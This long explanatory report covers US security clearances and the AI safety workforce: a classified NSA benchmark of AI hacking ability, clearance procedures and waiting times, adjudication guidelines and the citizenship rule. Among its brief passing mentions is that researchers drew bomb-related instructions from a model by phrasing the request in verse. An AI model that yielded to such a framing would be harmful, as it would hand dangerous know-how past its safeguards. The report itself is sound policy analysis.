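# Security clearances and the AI safety workforce

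## Clearances, classified AI oversight and the people it needs

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Information is classified when the government formally judges that its release would harm national security. Until recently, few people who studied the risks of AI had much reason to think about clearances or classified information. Then on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, and other agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The agencies use the test to decide which models they ask to see before release. Even AI experts cannot take full part in that work without a clearance.

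### How access to classified information works

US officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the damage they expect if it gets out. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, ties Confidential to "damage" to national security, Secret to "serious damage" and Top Secret to "exceptionally grave damage". Clearances have the same three levels, and a person with a Secret clearance may also handle Confidential material. The Department of Energy runs a parallel system for nuclear weapons data.

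A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified material, but the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which limits them to what their task requires. Under the 2009 order, the task must serve a government function, and someone in the executive branch must agree that it does. A cleared academic does not qualify just by wanting to check an agency's reasoning.

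Intelligence material is often classed as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which requires another approval on top of a clearance. Agencies divide SCI into compartments, admit people to each one separately, and keep it in specially secured rooms. So a researcher with a Top Secret clearance for one project could still be unable to see the NSA's test of hacking ability.

A clearance requirement limits access to people the government has vetted and approved, so it excludes Americans who have not been cleared. Americans need no vetting under a rule based on citizenship or immigration status, such as the June 2026 export order that cut foreign staff off from Anthropic's models.

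### Who does AI safety work

The AI safety workforce consists of people who research, test or oversee the risks of advanced AI. Some work for frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop the most capable models. Safety teams at these companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and study how they work internally. These teams have more access to the models than anyone else in the field.

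The main civilian employer in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and official pages now call the center CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers sometimes gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff could probe for national security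 risks.

CAISI is small and has no permanent legal standing. The think tank IFP puts its budget at $15 million, while The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported about $10 million for the year. Obstacles other than clearances can also keep qualified people out. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to become CAISI's director. SecureWorld reported that he lost the post after four days, when White House officials objected to his Anthropic ties.

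The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is larger and better documented. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees there in May 2026, but the institute reports more than 100 technical staff alone, so the total is presumably higher. It reports funding of £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used, or six to nine times CAISI's budget. Its staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, and test leading models before and after release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company withheld from the public for fear that it could break into computer networks. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

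The institute also vets its staff, but foreigners can still work there. A 2026 job notice, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, requires a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the basic level of UK government vetting. The institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and only some roles require higher clearance. Applicants can be of any nationality. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses), is American. The United States, by contrast, clears only its own citizens, with narrow exceptions.

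Outside evaluators test AI models but are not part of the developer or the government. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who use or test them. Both depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Universities supply much of the field's basic research and most of its recruits. Academics also find faults in finished products. The New York Times noted that a group in Italy got bomb-related instructions out of a model by writing the request in verse.

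### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

In Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. The classified process measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that exceeds a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

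The order does not publicly define that term beyond the reference to the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is also classified. A developer without cleared staff may therefore have trouble telling in advance whether its next model will count.

The director of the NSA has the power to decide, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The scope of that power is unclear because the phrase "such a determination" comes right after the words about the threshold, and may refer only to where the threshold is set. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also covering the decision on each model, and objects that one official would then both write the standard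 and apply it, with no outsider in a position to catch mistakes. On either reading, CAISI has a modest role. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, while they build the process, but the NSA director is not required to consult Commerce on the decision.

In outline, a company that takes part asks the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The company and the government select those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The 30 days count back from the release to these partners, which may come well before the public launch. The framework that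 the agencies finished in August 2026 contains further detail, but they have not published it.

The agencies are also to share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". This covers the assessments but not the benchmark itself, so a company could learn how its model scored without seeing the tasks. Officials would choose the recipients, and could either write an unclassified summary for a wide readership or keep the results classified and show them only to cleared people with a need-to-know. The mention of "researchers" allows sharing with people outside the companies.

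The order never uses the words "security clearance", but its use of "classified" implies that some staff will need one. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to consider what staff they would need for classified evaluations and think about "obtaining or maintaining appropriate security clearances". The burden depends partly on the clearance level, which the order does not specify. The NSA does much of its own work at Top Secret with SCI access, so the level could well be high, but that is a guess. Waiting times are a concern at any level. Rosen and O’Brien warned in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that hiring and clearance move "at the speed of bureaucracy". Their colleague Theo Bearman found no role for outside evaluators in the benchmarking process.

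Trump gave no reason in the order for classifying the benchmark, but plausible ones are easy to find. A published set of hacking tests would show adversaries which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models on it until the scores meant little. The people involved may also handle unreleased models that can break into networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems creates a target for malicious actors. These concerns are a fair argument for vetting anyone given access, but a weaker one for withholding the threshold from those who have to plan around it, since a general description of the threshold need not reveal the tasks.

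Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. (Preclearance here means approving a model before release, not clearing people.) This provision governs only how officials may read section 3, and they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's most capable models. Later in June, OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after this no developer can regard the framework as truly voluntary. The inference that developers are under pressure is reasonable, but a company that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order. The Congressional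 Research Service worried instead that major developers might stay away and leave gaps in coverage.

### What remains unclassified

Most AI safety work falls outside these arrangements. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The AI Security Institute lists seven example research areas, and only one, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, directly overlaps with what the NSA measures. The others include alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), control (how to oversee systems that may not behave as intended), and the influence of AI on people's views. Researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits can pursue these subjects without a clearance, and section 3 does not classify their results.

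Even within the US government, much of the testing is unclassified. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The broad subject of AI-assisted hacking can therefore come up in both an open evaluation at CAISI and a classified one at the NSA. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks made in partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The NSA (2026) joined CAISI and other agencies in October 2026 to issue public advice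 on handling AI incidents.

Unclassified research is not always public, however. The British institute does not publish a good deal of its research and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the story to The Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd raised the reports with two White House officials later that month in *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI has still published some work, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But a clearance does not give a researcher access to an unclassified report that CAISI has chosen not to publish.

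The order therefore classifies only a small part of the field, though an influential one, since the NSA's decision determines which models the government asks to examine first. That part could grow if the government adopts a proposal from Bearman, in Rosen and O'Brien, to consider biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, when it decides which models to cover. If the agencies did so through the same classified process, several more specialities would need cleared people. They have not announced this, but the intelligence agencies' interest clearly extends beyond one benchmark. In August a top NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super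 Intelligence Force", according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

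## How a clearance is granted, how long it takes and who is refused

An applicant for a security clearance needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a company that does classified work for one, and the sponsor must show that the job requires access to classified information. For example, a US citizen who tests models for hacking ability at a frontier AI company might need a clearance because her employer wants her to work on the NSA's classified benchmark. A colleague without US citizenship would almost certainly not get past the sponsorship stage, however well qualified.

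A company needs its own facility clearance, and it cannot put forward its whole safety team just in case. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that federal rules limit contractors to the minimum number of clearance requests they need and forbid them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The company can therefore nominate an employee only once it has classified work for her to do.

### From the questionnaire to the decision

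The researcher first fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years. For GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, asked officials how long this takes. They estimated 3 to 10 days for the form and another 2 to 5 if the applicant has to correct it. Mistakes can cost more than that. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), investigating agencies sent back 2.9% of cases between April and June 2026, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. The usual causes are incomplete forms, missing fingerprints and requests for the wrong level of investigation. (The council is the group of senior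 officials in charge of vetting reform.)

The investigation comes next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, conducts about 95% of the government's background investigations. Its investigators check police, credit and other records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know her.

If she were joining the NSA, it could investigate her itself, and she would probably wait longer. Intelligence agencies begin the process only after making a conditional job offer, and some add a polygraph (lie detector) test and a psychological or medical examination. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* says the whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average and that an existing clearance may not speed it up.

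An adjudicator then weighs the file against 13 official guidelines and decides whether the applicant is eligible. Software approves some of the simplest cases. The Performance Accountability Council counted more than 102,000 favourable automated decisions across 34 agencies in 2025.

If the benchmark involves SCI, she needs a further approval, which the published waiting times don't include. In March 2026, company representatives complained that the military departments had made no progress on inefficiencies in this step for more than a year, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). A Department of War official replied that an Air Force trial had cut the time by 60 to 80%, and promised to press for wider use of the trial's approach.

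### Interim clearances, monitoring and transfers

DCSA can grant an applicant an interim clearance, which the regulation calls "temporary eligibility", before the final decision if it has found nothing adverse about them. According to Jones, an interim clearance normally lasts no more than a year, the officials who control SCI decide for themselves whether to accept it, and the government can withdraw it with no right of appeal. Nobody publishes how long it takes to get one.

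Many new staff start work after a preliminary determination, which agencies make from the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks while the full investigation continues. In the quarter to June 2026, these determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts, which include Top Secret, and 11 days for moderate-risk posts, which include Secret. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start before a final decision. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies had responded to the latest request for data. Starting work does not by itself give someone access to classified material, so a new CAISI employee might spend months on unclassified evaluations before being able to discuss the NSA's results.

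Other recruits cannot start work at all while they wait for clearance. CISA, one of the agencies that Trump told to build the benchmark, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

Once cleared, the researcher enters continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking public and government records for problems such as an arrest. This has replaced reinvestigating people every few years, and DCSA stopped offering most of those reinvestigations in June 2026. DCSA estimates that it now learns of problems three years earlier for people in high-risk posts and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The system produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per hundred people each quarter,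 so a team of 40 could expect around two a year.

An alert can delay someone who already has a clearance. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, company representatives told DCSA that an open alert may stop a worker moving to a new contract or programme, and that there is no deadline for resolving it. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, adds that DCSA is now gathering more data on how it handles alerts. The usual waiting times do not include these delays.

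Transfers without such a problem are quick, at least inside the Department of War. An office there takes an average of one or two days to accept someone another office has already vetted at the same level or higher, down from 40 days in 2019. The council has no comparable figure for the rest of the government. The intelligence agencies warn that an existing clearance may not help, so a move to the NSA could take far longer.

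### How long company staff wait

In mid-2026, employees of companies that work with the Department of War waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 for initiation (the form and the sponsor's checks), 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. A first Secret clearance took an average of 197 days: 21, 59 and 117 for the same stages. DCSA presented these figures to a committee of officials and contractors, and ClearanceJobs published them. They exclude government employees and the intelligence agencies' own recruits.

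Waits were apparently shorter in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025). ClearanceJobs gave averages of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but these cover only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA has since switched to counting every case, as a new government standard requires, so the increases of 16 and 41 days reflect both longer waits and the change in method.

Suppose the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases still averaged 227 days in mid-2026. The overall average would then be 243 days if the slowest tenth averaged 387, which is easy to believe. For Secret cases, the same calculation requires the slowest tenth to average 566 days, more than three and a half times as long as the rest, which is possible but seems unlikely. On these numbers, Secret applicants are probably waiting longer than in late 2025, while the wait for Top Secret may not have changed much, or may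 even have fallen.

Top Secret clearances took 239 to 249 days in earlier quarters, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025), and 227 days in late 2025. Secret clearances went from 140 to 168 days over the same earlier quarters, then fell to 156. Investigation took up most of the time in the earlier quarters, but adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels.

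### Why a smaller backlog has not meant a shorter wait

DCSA had about 259,000 investigations waiting or under way in late fiscal 2024. It cut that to roughly 109,000 by the end of 2025 (a figure first reported as 117,000) and to 100,696 in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. This fall of more than 60% in about 18 months helped applicants in one respect, because investigations became much faster.

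DCSA's Donna McLeod told the March 2026 meeting that the push to clear investigations had sent a "massive influx" of cases to adjudication, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes. The resulting backlog was about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases. The inventory that officials cite as a sign of progress covers only investigations, so it excludes cases awaiting adjudication, even though those applicants still cannot see anything classified. McLeod expected adjudication times to improve by the next quarter. In mid-2026, adjudication was still the longest part of the process, with averages of 126 and 117 days.

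Clearing a backlog can also raise the average wait, because agencies record the length of a case when it ends. Suppose an office closes ten 100-day-old cases one month, then ten 100-day-old cases and ten 400-day-old cases the next. Its backlog shrinks faster in the second month, but its average time rises from 100 days to 250. The Performance Accountability Council attributed high average waits in late 2025 to the completion of older cases. The effect should fade as the old cases run out.

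The backlog has grown again since the spring, reaching 121,000 by June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's main report. The report attributes the growth to higher demand and to continuous vetting, whose follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter. The council's supplement also mentions a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. If the investigators fall behind again, new applicants could face slow investigations as well as slow adjudication.

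DCSA hopes that AI will help. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that an official there described using it to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. Parts of the work may well now take hours instead of months, but a company employee's Top Secret investigation takes 97 days on average, which suggests that the typical applicant has not yet benefited.

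### Why the official figures differ

The waiting time for a Top Secret clearance is 67 days in one official document and 243 in another. Both figures can be right because they cover different people and different parts of the process. The table compares DCSA's figures for company staff with the Performance Accountability Council's figures for the whole government and for investigations alone.

| What the average covers | Period | Top Secret | Secret |
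|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff, whole process, all cases | Mid-2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| Company staff, whole process, fastest 90% | Oct–Dec 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90% | Oct–Dec 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |
| DCSA investigations only, all cases | Apr–Jun 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |
| DCSA investigations only, fastest 90% | Apr–Jun 2026 | 67 days | 49 days |

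The figures for investigations use the high-risk and moderate-risk groups, which include some jobs with no access to classified information. The most useful comparison is between the two rows that cover the whole process for October to December 2025, because they use the same method. Company staff waited 22 days longer than the government-wide average for Top Secret and 64 days longer for Secret. An AI company that plans around the government-wide average will therefore underestimate the wait.

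The two investigation rows show that Top Secret investigations average 82 days overall and 67 days for the fastest 90%, so the slowest 10% must average about 217 days. People with relatives abroad or a complicated history are likely to be in that slowest group.

Officials also measure processing time from different starting points. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance system, has counted from the day the applicant submits the form. That omits the time spent filling in and correcting the form, which is up to 15 days according to GAO. The office planned to include this time from fiscal 2026.

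Some published numbers change without explanation. Jones noticed that the council put the government-wide Secret wait for late 2025 at 104 days in one report and 92 in the next. The published figure for Top Secret investigations in January to March 2026 rose from 57 days to 90, though the 57 may cover only the end of that quarter. The investigation backlog for June 2026 is 121,000 in the council's main report and "over 152K" in its supplement. Counting the 27,000 follow-up cases in only one total would explain most of that gap, but the council does not say whether it did so.

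GAO found deeper faults in the data when it used individual case records to recalculate 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024. It found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics that measured waiting times, 36 were wrong, and a third of the 42 were off by at least 20%. GAO did not choose the agencies or statistics at random, so these percentages can't be generalized to the whole government.

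One error affected the reported times for 95% of clearances across the government from 2020 to 2024. To find the average for the fastest 90% of clearances, DCSA should have removed the slowest tenth once, by total time, and used the remaining cases for every stage. But it also removed the slowest tenth at each stage separately, which made each stage look faster than it was. The General Services Administration's initiation time, for example, was reported as 28 days when the correct figure was 36, and the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) appeared to meet a target for contractors that it had missed. DCSA says it corrected the method from October 2024, before any of the figures in the table, but the auditors found that the Director of National Intelligence's office had no proper process for testing the data that agencies send in.

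Better records depend partly on a computer system that is years late. The Pentagon began work on the National Background Investigation Services in 2016, after hackers had reached the vetting files of more than 22 million people. It planned to finish in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal 2027. A GAO director told Congress that the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it will replace, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031 (Czyz 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because the project's managers have not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project or how likely such delays are. The managers reply that this kind of analysis does not suit their method of developing software in small steps. Given the record so far, the system may not shorten the wait for people who apply in 2027.

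### Forty researchers and a 30-day window

Suppose a company that already had a facility clearance and a classified contract nominated 40 researchers on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order. At the mid-2026 averages, Secret clearances would arrive around 16 December 2026 and Top Secret ones around 31 January 2027. Some researchers would hear earlier, one might lose nearly two weeks to a rejected form, and the slowest four could wait well into 2027. If the work involved SCI, the process would take longer. The Institute for Law & AI, which studied how quickly the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, says Top Secret clearance with SCI access usually takes six months to more than a year.

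The average wait for a Top Secret clearance is eight times as long as the order's 30-day window for government access to a covered frontier model. If a company nominated its researchers only when the government asked for a model, initiation alone would take about 20 of those 30 days. Officials could still run their tests, since they need the model more than the company's staff. But the people who know the model best could not see or dispute classified results before release. Some of them might get interim clearances in time, but the company could not plan on this because waiting times for interim clearances are not published.

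New models also come out faster than clearances, so a researcher nominated to work on one model could easily get her clearance after the company has replaced it. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The 186 days from first to last are fewer than the average wait for a Secret clearance. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in 126 days, with GPT-5.1 in between.

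The delay in getting clearances is mainly a problem of starting late. A clearance is granted to a person rather than for a particular model, so a company with 40 cleared researchers can use them for each later review, as long as they stay and the work continues. The delay most affects companies new to classified work, new hires and any subject that the government suddenly decides to classify. The ban on stockpiling cleared staff makes it harder to prepare for any of these.

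### The guidelines that matter most for AI researchers

Adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. Each of its 13 guidelines lists facts that raise a concern and others that reduce it. Few of these facts settle a case automatically. Adjudicators must look at the whole person, including how long ago something happened and whether it is likely to recur, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

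Drug use is an obvious difficulty for applicants from the Californian technology industry. SEAD-4 treats any illegal use as a concern, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it, because federal law still prohibits it. Applicants can often overcome past use by pointing to the time that has passed, a record of abstinence and a signed promise not to use drugs again. SEAD-4 sets no fixed number of drug-free years. In 2021 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but should not decide a case by itself. However, a federal law, the Bond Amendment, forbids agencies to clear anyone who is a current unlawful user of a controlled substance. A researcher who uses marijuana legally under Californian law would therefore have to stop, and applicants who lie about their use on the form risk refusal and prosecution.

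The Institute for Law & AI warns that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage AI experts, especially from Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. Its summary of the problem doesn't include figures for how many experts are disqualified or discouraged. The government is cautious because illegal drug use may impair judgement and casts doubt on a person's willingness to follow rules. This concern is stronger for someone who still uses drugs than for someone who stopped years ago.

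Foreign relatives and contacts probably affect more of the field, since so many researchers were born abroad or work closely with people who were. Under the guideline on foreign influence, adjudicators ask whether a relative, friend, colleague or housemate heightens the risk that someone could pressure or manipulate the applicant. The country matters a great deal, as do the closeness of the tie and the relative's job. A naturalised citizen who phones her parents in China every week would face harder questions than a colleague with a cousin in Canada, though she can answer them with evidence of long and deep ties to the United States. Investigators may also need longer to check contacts abroad, so a researcher who eventually gets a clearance can still wait months longer for it.

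The concern is serious for this kind of work because threatening someone's family is an old way to obtain secrets. The guideline applies to risk, so adjudicators need not find that the applicant has done anything wrong, and two equally loyal researchers can get different decisions because of their relatives.

A separate guideline, foreign preference, covers the applicant's own acts. Holding a second citizenship or using the rights that come with it does not by itself disqualify a US citizen. Hiding a foreign passport from investigators or taking a job with a foreign government does raise a concern. An American who has worked at Britain's AI Security Institute would therefore have to explain that job, but it is unlikely to disqualify them, because SEAD-4 allows adjudicators to excuse ties to a country that poses little risk.

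Adjudicators check applicants' finances for unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns and wealth with no clear source, on the theory that people short of money may sell secrets and that unexplained money may be payment for them. Well-paid AI researchers should have less trouble here than most applicants. Large gains from company shares are acceptable if they are legal and documented. Substantial investments or property abroad can instead raise a concern about foreign influence. Government recruits may also face conflict-of-interest rules on their shares, but those are separate from the clearance decision.

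### Refused, or never counted

Refusal is rare. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's record of the March 2026 meeting, Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, said that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. His office lets company employees contest a refusal before it becomes final. The process starts with a statement of reasons, which lists the government's objections. Over a year, the office's lawyers reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

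At a 2% refusal rate, a company that nominated 40 researchers would expect about one to be refused. The rate for newcomers could be higher, because the 98% approval rate includes reinvestigations of people who had already passed. AI researchers may also differ from the average applicant, who is more likely to come from the military or a defence contractor. There are no published figures on the refusal rate for AI specialists, or on how many applicants of any kind are refused because of drugs or foreign relatives.

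The refusal rate also leaves out people who never apply. Some decide against it because they use marijuana, dislike questions about their friends or cannot put a career on hold for eight months. Others are never nominated, since an employer that can request only a limited number of clearances has good reason to pass over someone whose case looks slow or doubtful. If 20 of 100 qualified citizens never applied and the government refused two of the other 80, officials could report a success rate of 97.5% even though 22 of the 100 had no clearance.

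The government's Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work rather than go through vetting. It gives no number and admits that it lacks data on what applicants experience. It plans to start surveying applicants in December 2027, but that survey would miss researchers who never applied.

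## Why non-citizens cannot be cleared, and how many researchers that excludes

Researchers without US citizenship cannot apply for a clearance, unlike most of the other people missing from the refusal figures. American AI research depends heavily on people who came from abroad. It is hard to tell how many of them are still non-citizens, because the best-known statistics record where people were born or studied.

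### The citizenship rule

President Clinton set the rule in *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995). Under section 3.1, agencies may clear only "employees who are United States citizens" and whose history shows, among other qualities, loyalty to the country and "freedom from conflicting allegiances". The order also counts contractors, consultants and holders of government grants as employees, so the rule applies equally to an NSA analyst, an engineer whose company has a classified contract and a professor on a classified grant.

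The industrial security regulation (32 CFR Part 117) also requires companies to "make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may involve classified information. A company that wants to take part in classified evaluations therefore has to consider citizenship when it assigns people to teams, long before anyone fills in a clearance form.

Neither text explains the rule at length, but there are three likely reasons for it. A foreign citizen has legal duties to another state, and Chinese law, for example, requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence work. US investigators also rely on police, court and employment records, which they may be unable to obtain or trust when the records are held abroad. Finally, American prosecutors may be unable to bring someone to trial who leaks secrets and then returns to their home country.

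These are good reasons for caution about many foreign applicants, but citizenship is a crude way to act on them. A permanent resident who has lived in California since she was 12 may be much easier to investigate than a citizen who spent the past decade in Shanghai, yet only the citizen can apply. But a fixed rule is easy to apply and hard to contest, which matters to agencies that are instructed to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

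### Limited Access Authorizations

A non-citizen can occasionally see classified information under a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* distinguishes this from a clearance. An LAA permits access to particular material for one project, goes no higher than Secret, and ends when the project does. If the holder gets access to anything outside the project, DCSA treats that as a compromise of classified information.

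Under the regulation, officials may grant an LAA only in "rare circumstances". The person must have unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no readily available citizen who has a clearance or could get one. To meet the last condition, an AI company would have to argue that none of its American staff could do the work. It might succeed for the only person who understands a particular part of a model, but probably not for a whole team.

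Before applying, the company must obtain either a disclosure official's written decision that the person may have the information or an export licence from the State Department. The official responsible for the contract must then endorse the application. The company also submits a technology control plan, which sets out how it will keep the person away from other controlled material.

DCSA must approve the application before the researcher can fill in the same long questionnaire as a citizen. It then requires the slower type of investigation used for Top Secret, even though the LAA only allows access up to Secret. Citizens may get interim access while they wait, but the regulation prohibits this for non-citizens. Under the 1995 order, investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life, which could be impossible if the person recently left a country that does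 not cooperate with the investigators.

Even a researcher with an LAA probably could not work on the NSA's benchmark. An LAA does not cover Top Secret material, intelligence information, communications security information, nuclear weapons data, or anything that US officials have not judged releasable to the holder's own country. It would therefore not cover the benchmark if the benchmark is Top Secret or if the NSA treats it as intelligence. If the benchmark is only Secret, a British researcher would need US officials to decide that Britain may have the information. A Chinese researcher would need the same decision about China, which officials would almost certainly not make for a test of hacking ability, whatever the researcher's own record.

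The 1995 order lets the head of an agency, or a designated senior official, make exceptions to the country limit and the ten-year requirement for "substantial national security interests". The regulation's provisions on LAAs for company staff contain no matching exception. There seems to be no published total of LAAs, so the wording of the test is the best evidence of how rare they are.

### Green cards, second passports and naturalisation

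A green card makes no difference to clearance eligibility. The 1995 order puts "immigrant alien" employees in the same section as other foreign nationals, so even a permanent resident of 20 years can get at most an LAA. Export controls, by contrast, treat permanent residents much like citizens, so green card holders were exempt from the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

Dual citizens are eligible for a clearance if one of their citizenships is American. According to Tully Legal's *Security Clearance Issues for Dual Citizens*, they may keep their foreign passports and may see material marked NOFORN, which the government withholds from foreign nationals. Being born abroad doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant either, according to ClearanceJobs' *Guideline C and Security Clearances* (2026).

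Naturalised citizens become eligible on the day they take the oath, and the regulation accepts a naturalisation certificate as proof of citizenship. Adjudicators apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD-4, 2017), which forbid discrimination by national origin. A naturalised researcher's relatives abroad may still count against her, but unlike a non-citizen, she can answer that concern with evidence.

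Becoming a citizen can take much of a career. The EB-2 green card is a common route to permanent residence for professionals with advanced degrees. According to *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chinese applicants waited about four years for one, and Indian applicants whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11. The Cato Institute projected a 54-year wait for Indians who joined the EB-2 and EB-3 queues in 2018. Permanent residents normally have to wait another five years before they can apply for citizenship.

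On those figures, a Chinese researcher would become eligible for a clearance about nine years after joining the queue, and an Indian researcher after at least 16. Some people become eligible sooner, for example by marrying a citizen or by qualifying for a green card as someone of extraordinary ability. Others may not want to naturalise, because neither China nor India lets people keep their citizenship after taking another, and they would have to give up their passport and perhaps the right to live near their parents.

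### What the statistics on foreign researchers measure

Frontier AI companies do not report how many of their researchers are non-citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* noted in July 2026 that company-level figures are not public even for the broader category of foreign talent. Estimates have to start from studies of the wider field.

The most quoted figure, 70%, comes from CSET. It ranked authors with US affiliations by the number of AI papers they published between 2010 and 2021, by citations and by h-index, a measure that combines the two. It took the top 100 from each list, which gave 217 people after removing duplicates, and searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for signs of a foreign background. It found them for at least 152 people, or 70%. China was the most common country of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

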